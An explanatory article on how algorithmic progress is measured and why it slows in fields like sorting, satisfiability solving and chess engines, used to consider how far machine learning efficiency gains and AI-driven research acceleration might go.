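# Algorithmic progress in mature computational problems, and what it says about limits in machine learning

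## What algorithmic progress is, and what a slowdown can mean

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same result with less computation, or a better result with the same computation. It doesn't include faster chips, which speed up good and bad methods alike. For some problems, including chess, sorting, data compression and multiplying large tables of numbers, the record of algorithmic progress covers several decades, and in many cases the gains have become smaller or rarer.

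Such a slowdown can mean that the best possible algorithm is close, that researchers have moved to other problems, or that the test no longer detects improvements that are still happening. The distinction matters for machine learning, where the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen steeply for about a decade and nobody knows how long the fall can continue.

### Problem size, growth rate and headroom

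A simple way to put 1,000 file names in alphabetical order is to search the whole list for the name that comes first, move it to the top, and repeat with the remaining names. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives a typical count of 0.5(n² + n) steps for this kind of sort, where n is the number of names, or about 500,000 steps here. A better method, merge sort, puts the names in ordered pairs, merges the pairs into ordered groups of four, the fours into eights, and so on. For 1,000 names, it takes ten rounds and at most 8,977 comparisons. If both programs run on the same machine and their steps take equally long, merge sort is about 55 times faster, and this ratio is called the fixed-hardware gain.

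The gain depends on the problem size, n, which is the amount of input, so saying that an algorithm is a certain number of times faster means little without giving n. With a million names, the simple method needs about 500 billion steps and merge sort about 19 million, which raises the gain from 55 to about 26,000. Sherry and Thompson show the same effect for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the item in a collection most similar to a given one. Progress there has produced a gain of 15 times for 100 items and about 4 million times for 100 million items.

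The growth rate describes how the number of steps rises with n. The simple sort grows as n², so a list twice as long takes four times the work. Merge sort grows as n log n, so a list twice as long takes only slightly more than twice the work. Growth rates ignore the constant factor, which is the number that multiplies the whole expression. Counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs and works well for small whole numbers, takes 4n steps. An algorithm that took 40n steps would have the same growth rate but run ten times slower. A large constant factor can also make an algorithm impractical despite a better growth rate. In 1990 Coppersmith and Winograd published a method for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with a better growth rate than earlier methods, but the constant factors of this method and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of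 no working implementation of any of them.

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can use fewer steps than a given amount. Take algorithms that sort by comparing pairs of items. A list of 1,000 names can be in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Finding the right order therefore takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. This bound does not apply to counting sort, which never compares two items. A barrier is a narrower result, a proof that one particular method cannot go beyond a certain point. Other methods may still go further.

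The limit is the best result that any algorithm, known or unknown, could reach, and headroom is the distance between the best known algorithm and the limit. Some limits are known exactly. For example, nobody can store a record of fair coin tosses in less than one bit per toss on average. For sorting 1,000 names by comparison, the limit is between 8,530 and 8,977 comparisons, so merge sort has at most about 5 percent of headroom. For many problems, though, the best lower bound is far below the best algorithm, so the size of the headroom is a matter of opinion.

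### Why the end of the gains matters for machine learning

In machine learning, algorithmic progress is usually measured by efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the effect as equivalent to having more chips.

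The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which correspond to doubling times from seven or eight months down to two. Part of the spread comes from the estimates' assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that each innovation saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but notes that the saving may be larger at some levels of capability than at others. If so, there is no single rate, and the estimate depends on which model is used as the starting point.

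The rate of algorithmic progress matters because AI systems may come to do the research that produces the gains. Each improvement in efficiency would then let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would look for the next improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how the growing supply of AI labour speeds progress up while diminishing returns slow it down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The net effect depends on the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without any new hardware if this number is above one, and fades if it is below one.

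Current estimates are almost exactly at that threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the model, self-sustaining acceleration also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, but this condition looks easier to meet. Across simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs, the acceleration occurs in 49 percent of cases. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli concludes that learning the rate of efficiency progress would reduce the uncertainty more than learning all the other inputs together.

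Even a precise figure for today's rate of progress would not show how the gains will end, because a steady trend is compatible with both a distant limit and a fairly close one. Tadepalli's model assumes that new ideas get harder to find in the same proportion no matter how far the technology has advanced. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that diminishing returns in models of this type can slow progress but never stop it, and that this is a by-product of the equations. A ceiling has to be added separately. In the simplest version, which Ord also gives, a quantity A with a ceiling K grows at a rate of k(1 − A/K). When A reaches 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 1 percent slower than at the start, a difference too small for any measurement of machine learning efficiency to detect. Yet at an initial pace of threefold a year, A would reach half the ceiling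 about four years later.

Direct estimates of how much further machine learning algorithms can improve are weak. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the remaining improvement at 100,000-fold and labels the number highly speculative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, measured against the computation a brain uses up to adulthood, and that the upper limit on efficiency is probably far above the brain's. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases its estimate of the gains beyond the brain on guesses from people interviewed about possible improvements, with the results reviewed by others. The agreement on 100,000 is weak evidence, because the comparison with the brain was also one of the arguments for the GATE figure. If the number were right,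 it would allow about ten more years of gains at threefold a year, or under three years at sixtyfold a year.

Older fields such as sorting, chess and linear programming are useful comparisons because they have much longer records than machine learning, and in some of them mathematicians have proved where the limit lies. The limit for machine learning is unknown, and there is no example yet of its gains running out.

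### The debate that prompted the comparison

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tried to restate the disagreement so that evidence could settle it.

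Yudkowsky compared the process with a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If an AI gains less from improving its thinking than it puts in, the result is a "fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that many problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. Returns of about one give "combustion", a gradual rise in the growth of the whole economy, a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. Returns well above one give the explosion that Yudkowsky expected. The history of algorithms is relevant to which outcome is likely because it is a direct record of how much procedures improved when people put more thought into them.

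Katja Grace collected that record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), she reasoned that if future minds are software, their intelligence can improve as fast as the underlying algorithms can, so it is worth knowing how fast and how smoothly existing algorithms improve, and whether quick gains give way to slow ones. The six areas were Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In most of them, better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware.

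Grace cautioned that raw speeds of progress are a poor guide to the period after human-level AI, because researchers would be more productive and have far more money. She thought the relation between effort and results should transfer better. She also warned that a problem may attract attention because its progress was unusually fast, so estimates are often optimistic. Her data covered too few years to show the long-term course of particular problems, which is what matters for understanding how gains end.

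### Five causes of a slowdown

Sherry and Thompson later assembled a much larger collection of 113 algorithm families, each solving one problem, from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson write that the cause is unclear and suggest several possibilities, including that some algorithms were already optimal and that researchers had turned to approximate methods. Their measure may also explain part of the decline, since it counts only improvements in growth rate and leaves out even a tenfold cut in the constant factor.

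A slowdown can have at least five causes. Algorithms may be near the limit of what is possible; researchers may have exhausted one method; fewer people may be working on the problem; the measure may no longer detect improvements; or the hardware that suits the method may have stopped improving. Several causes can act at once, but only a nearby limit makes a slowdown permanent.

When progress slows because a limit is near, more effort or money cannot restore the old pace. The growth rate of comparison sorting has reached its limit, since merge sort already matches the lower bound and only constant factors can still improve. In the data, this kind of slowdown appears as best results that approach a proven lower bound, with each gain smaller than the last regardless of method.

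A field can also exhaust a method long before it reaches the limit of the problem. Ord separates the ultimate limits of intelligence from the limits of a paradigm, and notes that even an optimal neural network might fall far short of what the same computation could achieve in some other way. Progress within one method often follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. Once it flattens, it is hard to tell whether another curve will begin. Dwindling gains from one family of methods, while a wide gap to the best lower bound remains, suggest that the family is exhausted. A barrier proof for that family greatly strengthens the evidence, and a sudden return to progress under a different method confirms it.

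Fewer researchers produce fewer improvements, even if many remain to be found. In a slowdown of this kind, yearly gains fall in proportion to the number of people, papers or competition entries, and the gain per unit of effort holds steady. Effort is hard to measure, though. Grace notes that even when a chess program belongs to one person, an outsider cannot tell how many hours went into it or how much of the insight came from the wider community. Sherry and Thompson point out that, for approximate algorithms, the causation can also run the other way, because people may leave a problem after progress on it has slowed.

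Whether progress appears to slow can depend on how it is measured. Grace observes that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. When a translation program goes from 30 to 31 percent accuracy, hardly anyone benefits, but a point gained above 90 percent removes at least a tenth of the remaining errors. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their average score against each other. These ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so Ord points out that the same history of chess programs is a straight line in Elo and an exponential in the odds of winning. Some measures also have an upper limit. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, measures the length of job a model can complete using tasks that take humans up to 16 hours, and it does not use them to estimate anything longer. A measure has become insensitive if the curve flattens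 on the old test while the same programs continue to diverge on harder problems or on another scale.

Hardware is the least intuitive cause of a slowdown, because algorithmic progress is by definition improvement on the same hardware. But Hanson's *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013) suggested that hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates because faster computers let researchers test more ideas and adopt methods whose overhead was too heavy for small machines. If so, once processors that do one thing at a time stop getting much faster, progress on algorithms written for them should slow too, while algorithms for parallel chips should keep improving at the same pace. Sherry and Thompson later found that just under half of all algorithm families had barely improved, while 14 percent had far outpaced hardware. This weakens Hanson's premise that the rates were similar,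 but the prediction can still hold for particular fields.

Algorithmic progress in machine learning may depend on growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that if the gains in language model training come mostly from innovations that help only at large scale, then frontier developers have gained by factors in the tens of thousands and small developers by much less. Limits on the growth of computing power would then make new algorithms both harder to discover and less useful, so a shortage of chips or electricity would look like a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

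## Measuring gains at fixed hardware and fixed problem size

Computers get faster and people give them larger problems, and either change can hide how much better methods contributed. Measuring algorithmic progress therefore requires holding the task, machine and problem size constant. Fixing the task includes deciding how good the answer has to be, since a route within 1 percent of the shortest is usually much easier to find than the shortest one. The researcher runs the old and new methods on the same machine with inputs of the same size, and divides the old method's running time by the new method's to get the fixed-hardware gain. A gain of G over t years is a yearly rate of G^(1/t) − 1. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a comparison of versions of CPLEX, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, that found a gain of more than 1,000 times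 between 1988 and 1995. That is at least 168 percent a year, or a doubling every eight or nine months.

When the old program no longer exists, researchers can count steps instead. They work out from each method's published description how many operations it needs for an input of size n, then divide one count by the other. Counting works for methods from the 1940s and for inputs too large for anyone to run. But it treats all steps as equally fast, whereas on a real machine fetching a number from main memory can take far longer than adding two.

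The average yearly gain also depends on the end date chosen. The maximum subarray problem is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a row of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force method that takes on the order of n³ steps. Within two years he had cut this to n² and Michael Shamos had reached n log n, and in 1982 Kadane reached n. Sherry and Thompson record no better growth rate since then, and none is possible, because any method has to read all n numbers. For a million numbers, going from n³ to n cuts the number of steps by a factor of about a trillion. That averages roughly 250-fold a year over 1977 to 1982 but 93 percent a year over 1977 to 2019, although all the progress came in the first five years. Anyone looking for a slowdown needs the date and size of each improvement as well as the average.

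### 113 problems from the textbooks

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems without regard to how fast each one had improved. From the coursework of 20 leading computer science programmes, they identified 11 subfields that most of the programmes shared, then took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. From these 57 books they drew 113 problems that the textbook authors thought important and that had at least one research paper behind them, which excluded classroom exercises. Each problem had eight published algorithms on average, but only 1.44 of the later ones improved on the growth rate of their predecessors.

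The measure is the worst-case step count, the number of steps an algorithm needs for the hardest input of a given size. It requires no assumption about which inputs are typical, and papers usually report it. Besides constant factors, Sherry and Thompson leave out approximate and quantum algorithms. They also do not count memory savings or speedups from spreading the same work over several processors. For matrices, n is the number of entries rather than the length of a side, so a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has n = 1,000,000.

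For comparison with hardware, they used results from 1978 to 2017 on SPECInt, a standard set of test programs for processors. The outcome depends heavily on the problem size:

| Problem size (n) | Problems that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median problem overtakes hardware only at a size of about 1.06 trillion.

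These figures would exaggerate progress if better growth rates usually came with larger constant factors. Only 11 percent of the papers stated a full step count, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed counts from the published outlines of the algorithms. They could do this for the first and last algorithms of 65 percent of the families. For those families, the gains were nearly identical with and without constant factors. Constant factors could matter more in the other 35 percent, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge, because complicated algorithms tend to have both large constants and steps that are hard to count.

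The top 14 percent of families improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In these families, the first method took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplies the work, and a later one took time proportional to a fixed power of the problem size n. One example is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices, which affects the amount of work but not the answer. In an example from Liu's *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021), multiplying three matrices takes 432 multiplications in one order and 280 in the other. A chain of 20 matrices allows about 1.8 billion orders, and the original method checked them all. A method from 1973 takes on the order of n³ steps, or 8,000 for 20 matrices, and another from the early 1980s takes on the order of n log n.

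Just under half of the families barely improved, and Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether researchers had neglected them or had already found the best algorithms. To address this question, Liu collected the best known lower bounds for the same 113 families. By this count, 64 percent have already reached the best possible growth rate. They include 32 families whose best algorithms take only about as many steps as reading the input. Some of the 64 percent, like matrix chains, improved enormously before they reached the limit. Another 15 percent are close to the limit, where "close" means any gap that grows more slowly than n. That includes a gap of √n, which is a factor of 1,000 at a problem size of one million.

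The share of optimal families is also less certain than it looks. About 15 percent of the lower bounds hold only if an unproven conjecture is true. Liu also classes a problem as optimal if its best algorithm takes exponential time and the conjectures imply that every algorithm must. This ignores differences between exponential algorithms. For 40 items, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs about a trillion, while one that takes 1.3^n needs about 36,000. Sherry and Thompson likewise count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because both are impractical at the sizes they study. So some families that appear not to have improved may have improved a great deal for inputs of a few dozen items.

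### Size dependence and galactic algorithms

As the sorting example showed, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more work on larger inputs. Ignoring constant factors, going from n² to n log n steps cuts the work by a factor of about 100 for 1,000 items and about 50,000 for a million. If the improvement took ten years to find, the yearly rate of improvement is 58 percent at the smaller size and 195 percent at the larger one. Which of two fields appears to have improved faster can therefore depend on the problem sizes chosen.

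People with faster machines take on larger problems, so measuring gains at n = 1,000,000 includes a gain from a 1960s algorithm that few people could use at the time. An alternative measure is how much larger a problem the new method can handle in the same time. In the million steps that the n² method needs for 1,000 items, the n log n method can handle about 63,000. Sherry and Thompson considered this measure and rejected it because the result depends on the computing power assumed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a comparable dependence on scale in language model training.

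An algorithm with a better growth rate may be no faster on small inputs. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) warns that "Fancy algorithms are slow when N is small, and N is usually small." In extreme cases, the new algorithm is faster only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use. *Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) popularised the name "galactic", suggested by Lipton's colleague Ken Regan, for algorithms that have an excellent growth rate but that nobody uses to compute anything. One of Lipton's examples is a sorting network by Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi, which settled a long-standing theoretical question but has constant factors too large for practical use. Another is a family of graph algorithms that follows from work by Robertson and Seymour. David Johnson joked that, for any graph that fits in the known universe, he would rather run an algorithm taking n^70 steps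 than one taking a constant number of steps with one of their constants.

If an old method takes an^p steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes bn^q, with q smaller than p, the new one is faster once n exceeds (b/a)^(1/(p − q)). When the two powers are close together, even a modest difference in constants makes this size much larger. Volker Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which Lipton also listed, takes about n^2.81 steps for n-by-n matrices, while the standard method takes n³. A reader of Lipton's post calculated that if the standard method runs each step ten times faster, Strassen's catches up only when the matrices are about 155,000 wide.

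Commenters on the post argued at length about whether the handicap is really tenfold. Michael Mitzenmacher, who sets Strassen's method as a programming exercise, wrote that it clearly helps with matrices a few hundred wide. Others replied that his students were comparing it with a plain version of the standard method. A carefully tuned version does several multiplications at once and keeps the data it needs in the processor's cache, which can make it ten times faster or more. Strassen's method has since been tuned too, and *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) reports that the fastest programs for matrices more than about 1,000 wide are built on it. Whether an algorithm looks useful can thus depend on how much work went into the program it is compared with.

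Galactic algorithms can become practical later. Lipton gives changes in computer hardware and further refinement as two possible routes. Robert Gallager devised his error-correcting codes in 1960, but decoding them took too much computation for the machines of the time, and engineers largely ignored them until the 1990s. Better machines helped make them practical, and they are now in wide use. The simplest way to record what users gained is to take, at each date, the fastest method for the chosen machine and problem size. A galactic algorithm then counts only once it becomes the fastest, whereas Sherry and Thompson's measure counts it on the day of publication.

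### Six domains measured from performance

Grace collected performance records such as contest results, ratings lists and solver benchmarks. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone a year, where a stone is a handicap of one extra move at the start. Some solvers for mixed integer programming, which covers planning problems where certain quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year. Grace attributed about half of the progress in chess, Go and the physics simulations to hardware.

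Grace found that, overall, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. In terms of doublings, this means that while hardware became 1,000 times faster, better methods would have added a further gain of between about 30 and 1,000 times. The range is rough because she often had to estimate the hardware contribution and subtract it from the total. She could not separate the two in factoring, where the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, because the computing time spent on each record had risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990. In machine learning, she found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (AI Impacts, 2017), a later summary, repeats the 50 to 100 percent figure "with low confidence".

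The satisfiability contests gave Grace the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the organisers used the same processors in 2007 and 2009. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests, the best solving time fell by an average of 19 percent a year between 2007 and 2011. Gains were again larger on harder problems, at 24 percent a year for those that initially took more than 100 seconds and 9 percent for those that took under a second. The summary of Grace's report gives 5 to 15 percent a year for satisfiability, but the tables inside, which are the better source, give averages of 12 to 29 percent, depending on the type of problem.

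Algorithmic gains were larger relative to hardware gains in Grace's domains than for the typical problem in Sherry and Thompson's sample. In that sample, only 30 percent of algorithm families kept up with hardware even at a problem size of one million. The difference in method explains some of this gap, because performance records include constant-factor gains that growth rates leave out. Selection probably explains more. Grace's physics figures come from a report that argued for large-scale simulation, and she assumed that its examples were chosen to show progress. Sherry and Thompson similarly criticize a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers for claiming, based only on linear solvers, that algorithms had "vastly exceeded" processors in many areas.

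### How the measurement goes wrong

Old programs may run so long that testers have to stop them and record the time limit in place of the real running time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a benchmark covering 21 years of mixed integer programming solvers, in which each run was stopped after 30,000 seconds and that figure was recorded for every unsolved problem. Old solvers hit the limit more often, so the benchmark understates progress. If a new solver needs 30 seconds on a problem where the old one hit the limit, the recorded gain is 1,000 times, however long the old one would have taken to finish. A limit can also hide progress completely. In a set of satisfiability problems that Grace reproduces, one problem went from over 3,000 seconds in 1994 to 0.21 seconds in 1996, a gain of at least 14,000 times, while another stayed above 3,000 seconds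 in every year up to 2001. Solvers may have come much closer to solving the second problem, but this can't be seen in the data. Two signs of this error are a cluster of results exactly at the limit and a measured gain that grows when testers extend the limit.

Test sets assembled after the fact tend to contain problems that recent programs solve well, because people now work on those problems. The mixed integer programming benchmark came from the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells such solvers and had an interest in showing large gains. Grace found that retrospective collections of satisfiability problems showed much faster progress than contests did, and she recommends using problems that someone singled out before the progress happened. Developers may also tune their solvers to contest problems they have already seen. Grace checked for this using randomly generated problems, which were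 new each year. Progress on them was at least as fast, so tuning probably did not have a large effect. If a gain shrinks sharply on new problems, or if the old program wins on problems from its own period, the test set favors the new program.

Worst-case step counts can overstate or understate practical gains. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs, yet *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* notes that it is always fast on real ones. A worst-case history would therefore record a huge gain from the first method with a guaranteed polynomial running time, although people already using simplex might have noticed little change. Satisfiability solvers, by contrast, became much faster on industrial problems but still take exponential time in the worst case, so they would show no gain under Sherry and Thompson's rule. The pair's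 check on constant factors cannot detect either error, because it compares two ways of counting worst-case steps. Timing the old and new methods on ordinary inputs would reveal both errors, because the measured gains would differ widely from the calculated ones.

New methods may also depend on new machines. The satisfiability contests moved from computers with 2 GB of memory to computers with 32 GB in 2011, and the yearly reduction in solving time rose from 13 percent in the period before the change to 36 percent in the period that included it. Grace thought the difference was too large for the hardware alone to explain, but the contest data don't show how much of it came from solvers that needed the extra memory. A similar problem arose in 2008, when a ratings list for chess programs adopted faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other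 lists had kept their hardware and also showed a large jump, so Grace could tell that part of the gain was real. Without such a record, the best check is to run both generations of programs on both generations of machines, as *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) did with satisfiability solvers. If the new program's advantage shrinks on the old machine, some of the measured progress depends on the hardware.

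## Chess engines: draw rates, Elo compression and the distance to perfect play

Playing strength in chess has a definite limit, because the game is finite and both players can see the whole board. In principle, someone could start from every finished position and work backwards, marking each earlier position as a win, a draw or a loss with best play on both sides. A perfect player would never make a move that turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. Programmers have done this calculation for endings with up to seven pieces, and the tables take up about 140 terabytes, according to Hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. A game starts with 32 pieces, and no computer can do the calculation from there.

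Researchers don't have a perfect player's moves for comparison, so they can only measure chess programs, or engines, against each other. An engine searches ahead through possible moves, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best one. Testers run two engines on the same computer with the same thinking time and convert the result into an Elo difference. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. The expected score is 64 percent for a lead of 100 points and 91 percent for a lead of 400.

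### Old engines on new machines, and the reverse

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how little hardware a modern engine would need to do the same. Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a version of the free program that has dominated computer chess for most of the past decade, by limiting the number of positions it could examine per game and playing it against slower copies of itself and older engines. It still matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at a speed that a 486 home computer from 1994 could reach. Hippke concluded that better algorithms had been equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. The experiment kept memory constant, which probably overstates how well the old machine would play. The gain from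 better algorithms also shrank on still older computers, which are too slow to play well with any method.

A modern chess engine's advantage over an older one may differ between old and new hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. It proposes two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and testers find how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on current hardware, and testers find how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, while the second also includes adaptation to faster machines. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the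 experiment because he wanted to know how much software improves when people invest heavily in research.

Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so Hippke could not measure the gap between them from the results. Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, 3 from 2013 and 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the new one, which is equivalent to a software gain of 54 percent a year on fixed hardware. Over the same eight years, affordable processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, or 30 percent a year.

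The old version gained 189 Elo points from the eightfold speedup. That is half of the 379 points that separated the two versions on an independent rating list, but only 30 percent of the 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions. Hippke therefore attributed the remaining 50 to 70 percent of the progress to algorithms. The range comes almost entirely from the choice of scale, since matches between versions of one engine exaggerate the difference in strength. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed that longer games would give similar results. Because the two experiments used different engines and periods, they don't isolate the effect of adaptation.

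One reply to Christiano gave an example where the second match would be hopeless. KataGo, a neural network Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, and older Go programs cannot reach that level even on large computing clusters. But training such a network on machines from twenty years ago would have been impractical. Christiano had asked testers to exclude, or at least measure, any knowledge that engines gained from large amounts of computation, because including it would overstate what human research achieved.

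### Neural evaluation and the gains since 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with rules that people had written and tuned, such as rules for material and king safety. On August 6, 2020, the Stockfish team added a small neural network to do the scoring. Yu Nasu introduced the network's design, known as NNUE, in 2018 for the Japanese game shogi, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. In test matches of 40,000 games each, reported by Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish became much stronger once the network was in place.

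The new network needs no special hardware to play, but training it takes a lot of computation. The networks in Stockfish 18 were trained on more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine with a larger neural network. Comparing two engines on the same hardware therefore overstates algorithmic progress, because part of the improvement comes from the computation used in training.

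For each release, the Stockfish team publishes the Elo gain over an earlier version and the number of game pairs the new version wins for each pair it loses. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

| Release | Year | Compared with | Elo gain (up to) | Pairs won per pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | 2023 | 15 | 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | 2024 | 16 | 46 | up to 4.5 |
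| Stockfish 18 | 2026 | 17 | 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | 18 | 44 | more than 3 |

The last three gains total 136 Elo points in about three years, or roughly 45 a year. If matches between versions still exaggerate gains as much as they did in Hippke's comparison, the true figure is nearer 27. Grace's older estimate of 50 points a year, with about half due to hardware, implies about 25 a year from algorithms. On this evidence, the pace has hardly changed. The ratio of game pairs won to pairs lost fell from 12 to about 3, which could mean progress is slowing, but several of these figures are best cases, and the openings or time limits behind them may differ.

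A short pause in progress is also weak evidence of a limit. In August 2025, Uski's forum post *Stockfish 5 months progress?* reported a 400-game match in which the current development version scored 199.5 points against 200.5 for Stockfish 17.1, released in March. Another forum member objected that 400 games were too few, and with half the games drawn, the margin of error is about 24 Elo points either way. Uski also cited two much larger tests that found no progress. The next release, in January 2026, changed the network's inputs to include which pieces were under threat. It gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, compared with up to 20 for version 17.1.

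### How draws compress the Elo scale

When a new engine wins nine games for every one it loses, its Elo lead depends heavily on the draw rate. If half the games are draws, it wins 45 percent and loses 5 percent, for an average score of 70 percent and a lead of 147 points. If 95 percent are draws, it wins 4.5 percent and loses 0.5 percent, for an average score of 52 percent and a lead of 14 points.

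| Draws | Average score | Elo lead | Lead if it never lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 382 | unlimited |
| 50% | 70% | 147 | 191 |
| 80% | 58% | 56 | 70 |
| 95% | 52% | 14 | 17 |

An engine that beats its predecessor nine to one in decisive games leads by 147 Elo points if half of all games are drawn, but by only 14 if 95 percent are. If each generation kept that nine-to-one ratio while draws became more common, a chart of Elo by year would flatten as though progress were ending. At 95 percent draws, even an engine that never lost would lead by only 17 points. Confirming the 14-point lead would also take about 14 times as many games as confirming the 147-point one.

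In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke estimated that doubling the computation gains about 300 Elo points at very low speeds but only about 30 after ten doublings. Part of this apparent decline in returns to computation could come from the Elo scale, since faster engines draw more often.

To get more decisive games, organisers start engines from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a nearly winning advantage. The Stockfish team stopped using balanced openings for its progress tests in 2023 because so few of those games had a winner. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest for engines, 73 of 100 games were draws in 2020. The share was 52 percent in 2024 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 26 superfinal statistics*, 2024) and 47 percent in 2025 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025). Jeroen Noomen picked the openings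 for both later finals, and the engines had almost no freedom to depart from them. Pohl, who compiles unbalanced openings for engine testers, found 48.7 percent draws in 16,000 games that Stockfish played against other engines. Stockfish scored 69.3 percent and led its opponents by 147 Elo points on average, which almost exactly matches the second row of the table.

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may usually consult engines. At the top level, draws became so common that the old Elo system could barely extract information from the results. The International Correspondence Chess Federation therefore commissioned a new rating system in 2021, as *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes.

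Another way to avoid Elo compression is to measure how much extra computation the weaker engine needs to score 50 percent, as Hippke did. The Stockfish team states that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. The two versions are about three years apart, so that is a gain of about 75 percent a year, compared with 54 percent a year between 2013 and 2021. Progress on this measure shows no sign of slowing, though the six-fold figure is the developers' own.

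### What a high draw rate shows about perfect play

If perfect chess is a draw, better players should draw more often, and they do. In the first world championship match, in 1886, 75 percent of the games had a winner, compared with less than 25 percent in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In correspondence chess, the odds of a draw rise steadily with the strength of the two players. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that the draw rate in ordinary tournament chess rose from about 24 to 28 percent after neural engines became freely available in late 2020. A player rated 2000 now draws about as often as one rated 2144 did before. Ratings did not rise to match, because they compare players only with each other and miss any improvement that everyone shares. The pandemic also disrupted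 tournaments in 2020, although the higher draw rate lasted until at least late 2023.

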